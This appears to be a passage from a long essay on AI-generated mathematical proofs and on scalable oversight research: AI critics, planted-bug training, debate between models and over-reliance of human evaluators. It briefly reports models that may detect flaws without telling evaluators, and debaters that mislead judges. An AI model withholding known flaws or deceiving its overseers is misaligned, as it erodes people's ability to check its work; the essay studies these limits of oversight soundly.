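The first hint matters because most people believed the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if the same experts had met a month earlier and spent as long looking for a counterexample as they spent studying the AI's proof, they would have found one. If so, the proof was already within reach of human understanding, and the model's main contribution was to look where people had not. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look obvious. But several of the authors already knew the relevant number theory, and Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, soon convinced himself that it was correct. This suggests that the proof added to their understanding but was not beyond their ability to evaluate.

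No single author had to understand everything. Gowers says he lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail, and Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of the problem. Victor Wang says the argument was fairly easy to check because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

### Two partial results on the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new result on how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, and left every mathematical decision to the model. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it showed that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line. The highest proportion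 proved before was about 42%.

The model started with more than 600 ideas, ran about 60 subagents and wrote some 31 million tokens (over 20 million words) of mathematics. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and the proof was formalized in Lean. A different method later gave the same bounds, so the result depends less on one strange argument, although a second proof doesn't by itself show that anyone understands the first. Alpöge has since proved that all of the zeros lie on the line, so the percentage matters less than the method.

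According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the result that stood out among OpenAI's October papers was the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but the number theorist Alexander Dunn called this one "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

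The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, and both were among the number theorists who worked through it. By 19 October, 13 days after the release, they had begun to explain it. As with the unit distance proof, they already knew many of the parts and had to learn how the model combined them. They were probably the people best placed to do this, and a proof that drew on ten specialities might have no readers like them.

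### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* by how well people had digested them. A proof about an idealised fluid ranked first and has a readable write-up. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force ranked second. Its strategy is broadly clear, which is to build an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies nearby, but it still needs a properly written paper. The Riemann hypothesis ranked last because its proof existed only in Lean.

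One obstacle is the proof's length. Alpöge first suggested that the prose version ran to 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called that figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long to read. The other obstacle is the range of mathematics involved. From a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a vast network of links between number theory and other fields.

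People began to simplify the proof almost at once. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, both written with the help of AI models. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over prime powers, and two further estimates. It proves the estimates from known theorems, but it reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

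On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof, cutting it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. The new version proves exactly the same theorems and passed the same kinds of checks. It still doesn't show which steps matter, but it is much easier to search for an explanation.

On 2 December, Holtz (2026) built on all three of these in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate for a weighted sum over certain primes. The paper doesn't derive one of the bounds that the estimate needs. Readers of these accounts can therefore understand how the hypothesis follows from this central estimate, but they still have to rely at least partly on Lean for the estimate itself.

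Many people want to understand the proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge the day before Holtz's paper appeared, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

A much shorter human proof had seemed possible for a few hours. Alessandro Masullo's manuscript, described in the previous section, came out on the same day as Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil (2026) writes in *Hurried Announcement* that the mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it for months and it was "so far looking good". The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing it. The Chinese outlet 大皖新闻 reports in *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) that he had worked on it for 12 years, and that someone used AI to find errors in it within eight hours of its release. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said the errors would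 have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

One step in the draft later turned out to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the draft doesn't supply the missing explanation. An expert had found the argument promising after months of study, so a proof can be readable enough to persuade people and still fail. Masullo's draft had ideas that people could discuss, but it lacked the certainty of Alpöge's Lean files, which contained very little to discuss.

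### From a proof to a textbook

Tao's essay, based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, describes five stages in solving a problem:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or machines verify it.
3. Someone writes a clear account of it.
4. Other mathematicians digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The field works the result into its textbooks, usually in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao calls this canonicalisation.

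When people did all the work, the stages tended to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, taught it to students and wrote it up, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress in the other stages. AI makes this measure less reliable because it can finish the first two stages without the others. The unit distance proof has reached the fourth stage, while the full Riemann proof is still in the third.

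Tao predicts a backlog after each stage. He expects AI to produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up. Well-written papers will then overwhelm the volunteers who review for journals, and there will be too many published results to work into textbooks. He calls this "proof indigestion". The prediction assumes that AI will become reasonably good at research mathematics, which in August he asked readers to grant for the sake of argument. The results of the following three months make that assumption easy to accept.

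The first signs of a backlog predate OpenAI's October release. By August, the database of Erdős problems contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for the work. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them. Gusev and Bernal Neira met the same problem in their own research, where they set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science for a few weeks. They estimate that a full review of the output would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they couldn't throw the rest away.

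AI can help at some of these stages. Tao suggests that journals could use it to filter out papers with missing citations or inadequate checking, which would save experts' time. But he doesn't think a filter can replace acceptance by other mathematicians. He expects canonicalisation to gain the least from AI because it depends on mathematicians slowly reaching broad agreement about which ideas are central.

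### Does a proof have to be understood?

Some philosophers think that an answer nobody understands doesn't count as a solution. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proof, a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use for further work. In the past, logical proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could construct a very complicated one without understanding its main ideas, but AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

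De Toffoli and Duede want proofs to be both intelligible and complete. They point out that an intelligible proof with gaps can also hold a field back, and give Thurston as an example. Two critics argued in 1993 that one of his great theorems had become a "roadblock" because his proofs were too incomplete for others to build on. Masullo's draft is a more recent case of ideas presented without a complete proof.

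De Toffoli and Duede apply the distinction to Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They are right that the Lean files initially gave mathematicians little insight. But "empty" is too strong, because a correct logical proof settles whether the theorem is true, and the files have already given people something to simplify. Whether to call them a proof or a solution is partly a choice of words.

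In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) makes a more practical case for understanding. He argues that people need mathematicians' reasons as well as their answers, because people who lack understanding often ask the wrong question and so don't get the answer they need. He also describes how a good solution can help others. Maryna Viazovska solved a problem that he had worked on for years, and her proof opened up new research to which he could contribute. Learning only that the problem was solved would have given him much less.

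Cohn's counterexample is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He argues that even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians can't follow it. The comparison with AI proofs is imperfect, since nobody could run Mochizuki's papers through a proof checker. If an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed a checker, mathematicians could at least build on the result without understanding the proof.

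Mathematicians had been building on the Riemann hypothesis for decades before it was proved. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), hundreds of theorems assume it. All of these became unconditional on the day the proof passed its checks. The mathematicians who proved them already understood how each result followed from the hypothesis, but they hadn't been certain that the hypothesis was true.

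Knowing for certain whether a conjecture is true can also help people understand why. The first hint in Gowers's list for the unit distance problem was to look for a counterexample. A machine that proved the conjecture false without a usable explanation would have supplied that hint, and if Wood is right, experts could have found the rest. Such an answer is less useful when it confirms what most people already believe, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would.

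AI may also get better at explaining its proofs. Cohn finds current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and says they often produce messy arguments full of unnecessary calculation. However, Tao cites a test in which four AI systems attempted ten unpublished research problems, and experts graded the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed only minor revisions or none. The test used models available to the public in May 2026, and newer ones are stronger.

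Letovsky (2026) argues in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a proof usually becomes easier to understand when you rewrite it more briefly, using concepts people already know and defining any repeated pattern only once. A computer could search for shorter versions automatically. Sernau's rewriting shows how much can be gained, but also why length isn't a sufficient measure. Besides the 76,000-line version, his group released a "readable" one that is about four times as long.

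A polished explanation can even make learning harder. Tao points out that in a paper by a person, readers can tell where the difficulty lies from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. He calls this "natural friction". As a student, he learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. If an AI presents easy and hard steps equally smoothly, a reader may finish the proof without noticing its main idea.

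Cohn adds that nobody can understand mathematics deeply just by reading a good explanation, because people have to question the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. A better explanation can shorten this work but not replace it. For example, when Sawin improved the unit distance proof, the model had already supplied a correct argument, but he still learned more by trying to change it.

Mathematicians have accepted proofs that depended on computers before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases that nobody could check by hand. The proof was controversial at first, but mathematicians came to accept it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also relied on long computations, and a later formal proof removed the remaining doubt.

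Both times, though, people devised the strategy and could explain it, and used the computer to work through a large number of cases. These precedents support trusting a long proof that a machine has checked. They help less with understanding the Riemann proof, where Claude supplied much of the argument as well as the calculations, and people are still working out what the strategy was.

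## Critiques and debates that help people find errors in AI output

Most AI output comes without a formal proof, and few people have weeks to study an answer before rating it. As they judge it, one model can point out possible flaws, or two models can argue for opposite answers. While it is available, either kind of help could raise the ceiling on what people can evaluate.

### Why it helps to point at a flaw

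Suppose you ask an AI for a Python function that opens files, but only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, use this task as an example. A simplified version of the AI's answer might look like this:

```python
def open_safely(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
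    return open(full_path)
```

A Python function works out a file's full location and refuses to open it unless that location starts with `/safedir`. The check looks reasonable and would pass most tests. An AI critic warned that users could get around this kind of check with a similarly named folder. With that warning, even someone who hardly knows Python can confirm the problem, because `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function will open it.

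With the critique, the reviewer only has to test that case, instead of having to think of it among all the odd inputs someone might try. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the many mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find.

Some parts of a critique are harder to check. The critic also warned about symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) and suggested comparing the paths with the function `commonpath`. In the code above, this would fix the problem with similar names but not the one with links, because `commonpath` only compares the text of the paths. A reviewer who can confirm a flaw may still not know whether the suggested repair is enough. For some tasks, checking the criticism is as hard as judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan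 to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions that may depend on climate predictions.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Paid labelers then read summaries that answered a question about a text, and listed every flaw they could find. Each question had three summaries: one by a model, one by a person, and one in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. One labeler reviewed each summary alone, and another reviewed it with eight critiques by the model.

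Labelers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws, and they found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. The result on hidden flaws is more convincing, because people who see a long list of complaints might accept bad ones. That doesn't seem to have happened much here, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques written by assisted labelers to be valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers.

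Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were things the summary had left out. People spent up to about ten minutes on the task and were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed. A patient reader could probably have found most of these flaws alone, so the critiques mainly made up for limited attention. The models had also learned from critiques written by the labelers, so they probably didn't point out anything that no labeler could have noticed.

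The same study looked for flaws that a model can detect but doesn't state. The researchers had the model write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways. In one, they used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. In the other, the model had to write out a flaw in each summary, and a person judged whether it was real and how serious it was. The gap is

gap = quality of summaries chosen by the model's estimate − quality of summaries chosen by its critiques.

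For summaries the gap was positive, and it didn't shrink as models got larger. This suggests that a model can sometimes tell that a summary is bad without giving its evaluator a usable reason. The paper also gives a less worrying explanation: the model may recognise a careless labeler's writing style without knowing of any particular flaw. The gap was also positive for logic puzzles, but negative for addition and a set of reading questions.

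Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their critiques of their own summaries improved even faster with size. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this trend to hold in general.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In the summary experiment, nobody had a reliable answer key. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The researchers choose a task that a model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants use the model to get the best answers they can without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In this first experiment, existing answer keys took the experts' place.

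Participants chatted with an assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers school to professional level. The other had only five minutes to answer each question about stories of around 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset.

| | Person alone | Model alone, at its best | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
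| Timed story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% |

These results come from eight people. The researchers hired ten but excluded one from each group who, without assistance, scored far above the others and above the model. The exclusions fit the design, which requires participants who know less than the model, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

Participants described sensible ways of questioning the assistant. They asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer, or presented each option as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

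But the exam result doesn't require any such skill. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a one-in-four chance each time. A score of 57% means that *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.57, so *k* is about 0.43. Now suppose the person accepts the assistant's answer whenever they would have guessed. Asked directly, without the techniques behind its best score, the assistant was also right 57% of the time. The new score is

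0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which is what participants achieved. This assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the other questions are no harder than average for the assistant. The second assumption is probably too generous, so participants may have done some real evaluation as well.

*Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and suggests the same explanation. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant, though they may also have talked longer about questions they found hard. Deferring to the model when a person doesn't know the answer adds less as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't.

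The same paper reports an experiment in which 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew little about these subjects and scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, below the 75% the model scored by itself. Each person got one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 ended up with the right answer. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer from what it said, or did both. So people successfully questioned the model on about a fifth of these mistakes.

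### Critics trained on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved from exam questions to code that people had actually asked ChatGPT to write. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, in four steps:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into code by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
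3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
4. The critic trains on these rankings through RLHF.

Because contractors planted the bug themselves, they could tell whether a critique had found it. When they ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse. Planting bugs therefore lets people give reliable feedback on a task they would otherwise find hard to judge.

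Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques for comparison, spending about 50 minutes on each. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% of cases with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did. An earlier rater had already noticed the natural errors, so they were easier for people than the planted bugs.

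CriticGPT also invented bugs. The researchers could adjust this by having it draft 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward predictor's score + *λ* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims and trivial complaints. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training, since an evaluator who believes a false claim may mark down good code.

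When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own but with fewer invented bugs. CriticGPT therefore found nearly all the bugs, and the contractors helped by removing some that it had invented.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of the time judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. Because the critic also selected which answers to review, the gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much a critique helps someone who is already looking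 at a bad answer.

Current models can find mistakes in published research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper gave numbers in the wrong order, which made a reported heart rate impossible. Another was the only reviewer to ask how a device could have "no passivation" (no protective layer) and also a coating of parylene, a protective plastic. A scientist can confirm either mistake from the paper in a minute. Whether other criticisms are valid depends on what the research was for. When Gemini 3.0 criticized one method, an expert replied that the method might be intended to approach an existing level of accuracy with less computation, rather than to exceed it.

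### Debate between people

When an AI critic reports no flaws, the evaluator has nothing to check, as with an AI referee of proofs. Debate could help because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which makes an unchallenged claim somewhat more believable. The method depends on the original 2018 proposal's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate did not help judges in the first tests on questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions from QuALITY. Judges had 90 seconds to choose an answer and could look at the whole story in that time. Some also saw passages the writers had selected, and others saw both the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but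 adding the arguments did not. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the writers also answered each other's arguments, but judges were still no more accurate than without the arguments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of stories and got a different result. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, argued over several rounds. The judges saw none of the story except short quotations that the debaters chose and the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. They picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of cases in which a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

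Accuracy isn't the whole story, because judges also stated how confident they were. The researchers scored them by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Somebody who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for single advisers. So judges of debates did only slightly better than an honest shrug, because confident mistakes cost so much, and judges with a single adviser did worse.

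### Debate between models

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% of the time with a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one.

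A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model drafted 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of it chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges, who again saw only quotations from the stories, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

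Several differences between the experiments could explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. Their judges had the story in front of them, so reading the arguments left less time to read the story. Judges in the later studies had only the debate. They also had more time and more practice, and Khan and colleagues kept only the best 21 of 30 judges, based on their explanations and how often they agreed with each other.

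Michael and colleagues' judges did better with debates than with single advisers, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and the single advisers revealed 5.8%. The quotations alone therefore don't explain the success of debate. In just over half of the mistakes that judges made with a single adviser, a dishonest adviser had kept from them key evidence that an opponent could have quoted in a debate.

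Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested debate on material other than stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o debate factual claims about COVID-19 before 68 judges, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, but fell from 61% to 60% after a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued against it.

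The newest study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no text that was hidden from them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 51% to 49%, after they heard from a single adviser.

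That gain is smaller than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people whose right answers rose from 38 to 53, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. A debate that only made people doubt their misconceptions and guess would have brought them up to 50%. Another group did better. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate but before they discussed it with others. Discussion added nothing, but combining the judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65%.

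| Study | Debaters | What judges had besides the debate | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Nothing | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Nothing | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Their own knowledge of COVID-19 | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Some prior beliefs, often wrong | 58% | 49% |

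The recent studies confirm that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one adviser who may be lying. They also support Khan and colleagues' result over the earlier finding that debates between models are no better than a single model adviser. They don't overturn Parrish and colleagues' result, because none of them gave judges a limited time to look at the evidence themselves. If people can consult the source, reading a few well-chosen passages may still be more useful than reading arguments about it.

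The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it argues for a side chosen at random, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually argues for its own answer. *Confirmation bias* used the more realistic kind of adviser. Participants who read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it scored 73%, against 69% for those who didn't. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the model's 75%. But seeing both arguments clearly helped in the cases where the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight.

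### When the judge is also a model

Developers would like to replace the human judge with a cheaper model. Many debate experiments do this, but their results are a poor guide to how people would do. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate helped both kinds of judge, but models reached 76% accuracy and people reached 88%. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. The study didn't vary persuasiveness in this way for human judges.

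In Carro and colleagues' study, the same debates that helped people had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little to gain from a debate, and a clever argument for the wrong side could lead them to a wrong answer.

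*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce training rewards with no person involved. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also reports that *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four kinds of oversight and found that debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the gap widened.

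### Better judges or better critics?

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, so a judge can't do well by deferring to the model. If judges are right more than half the time, the arguments must be helping them. Debate results are therefore better evidence than the exam results that AI raises the ceiling of human evaluation, because deference alone could have produced the whole gain on the exam questions.

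Some of that gain may come from the models being bad at lying. Khan and colleagues note that developers train these models to be honest, and warn that debate may work less well with a model that is good at deception. But that can't be the full explanation, because the human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study were good liars. They fooled judges 40% of the time when they argued alone for the wrong answer, yet judges still got 84% of the human debates right.

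Debate can raise the ceiling on what people can evaluate and still be a bad way to get answers. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before reading any debate, while people answered 58% correctly after reading one. Anyone who trusted the model would have done better to ask it directly. Debate is worth using only when a developer has reason to think a model's answers may be wrong or dishonest.

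Whether a critique improves an evaluator's own understanding depends on what the evaluator does with it. A reviewer who sees that `/safedir_private` gets past the check has judged that bug for themselves, even if they might never have found it alone. But McAleese and colleagues noticed that their contractors sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. A contractor who accepts a comment about an unfamiliar library without judging it, because the critic is usually right, is more like the chess spectator who reads out the engine's score. McAleese and colleagues didn't record how often this happened, but the contractors did remove invented bugs, so they weren't accepting every comment.

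*EduPanel* (2026) measured this more directly, using an AI system that assesses teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its assessments and asked experts whether they agreed with each assessment. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but missed more than half of the errors. They caught more of the false positives (51%) than the false negatives (40%), as you'd expect if it is easier to check a claim than to notice that one is missing.

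All these experiments used tasks that some people could judge without AI, since the researchers needed to know the right answers. A person can read one of the stories in half an hour, and most of the code was short and fitted in one file. McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to explain, and they didn't test whether critiques help with those. If a critic reports that a program fails because of how forty files interact, the report may well be right, but checking it could take a reviewer as long as finding the bug without it.

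## When assistance leads evaluators to repeat the model's errors

An evaluator who can't check what an AI assistant tells them has to decide whether to believe it. If the assistant is usually right, believing it will make their ratings more accurate. But a developer who already has the assistant's answer learns nothing from a person who repeats it.

People add information only where they are right and the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Someone who copies its answers also scores 80 and corrects none of its 20 mistakes. Someone who works alone might score only 70 but correct 12 of those mistakes. The copier is more accurate, but the person who works alone is more useful for finding the model's mistakes.

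### How to measure what people add

Researchers call it *complementarity* when combined human and AI judgements are more accurate than the better of the two alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no property, and notes that a person and an AI who exchange information may settle on an answer that neither had proposed. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations typically did better than either alone when the person was initially more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

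This yes-or-no test doesn't show whether people still catch the model's errors. Shi and colleagues therefore report people's accuracy separately for two sets of items:

- *q*₀ is the share people get right among the items the model gets wrong.
- *q*₁ is the share people get right among the items the model gets right.

If the model is right with probability *a*, people's overall accuracy is

*a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀.

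*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong, and it lowers *q*₀. But trusting the model also raises *q*₁, which has more weight in overall accuracy when the model is usually right, so accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of its errors.

A high *q*₀ alone isn't enough, though. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always contradicts the model has a *q*₀ of 100% and a *q*₁ of 0%. Someone who copies the model has 0% and 100%, and someone who tosses a coin has 50% and 50%. In each case the two scores add up to 100%, and the total rises above that only for a judge who can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

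### A test on 3,957 items

Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them close to the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, and they gave 35,613 judgements. Three people rated each item without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer.

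Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of items people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would have scored 78.0%. Sonnet's errors also overlapped less with people's than with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the other model in the study. On one set of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. (People were also too cautious, and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted.)

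For the first kind of help, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. Because people tend to defer to a model's favourite, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid how confident Sonnet was in each.

For the other kind, Gemini divided the question into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest for them. It then either combined the answers into a final one for the person to review or divided the unresolved parts further. The aim was to focus people's effort where the model was unsure, but it often left them almost nothing to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

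Both kinds of help made people much worse at catching the model's errors. Seeing candidate answers lowered people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and working through subtasks lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong. On the items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. As a result, overall accuracy fell only slightly with candidate answers, from 62.5% to 61.7%, and rose to 64.5% with subtasks.

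Results on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine treats groups of people differently, probably because the help included information that the raters didn't have. But on detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

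### The same result for 1,000 items

With 1,000 items, Sonnet would be wrong on 347. These are the numbers that people would get right:

| | People alone | People with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Total | 625 | 617 |

With the candidate answers, people correct only 71 of Sonnet's errors, down from 127. As a result, even someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet could get only 724 items right, down from 780. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the candidate answers made little difference, because the total falls by only eight.

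The result for subtasks is less clear-cut. Gemini would be wrong on 366 of the 1,000 items. People alone would correct about 132 of these errors, and people with subtasks about 80. Yet people with subtasks were slightly more accurate overall than either people alone or Gemini alone, which meets the usual definition of complementarity. Sonnet alone was slightly more accurate than people with subtasks.

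Whether the subtasks helped depends on the developer's goal. A developer who needs one answer per item, and has only Gemini, should prefer the assisted answers. A developer who wants to catch as many of Gemini's errors as possible should prefer people working alone, though they also raise more false alarms.

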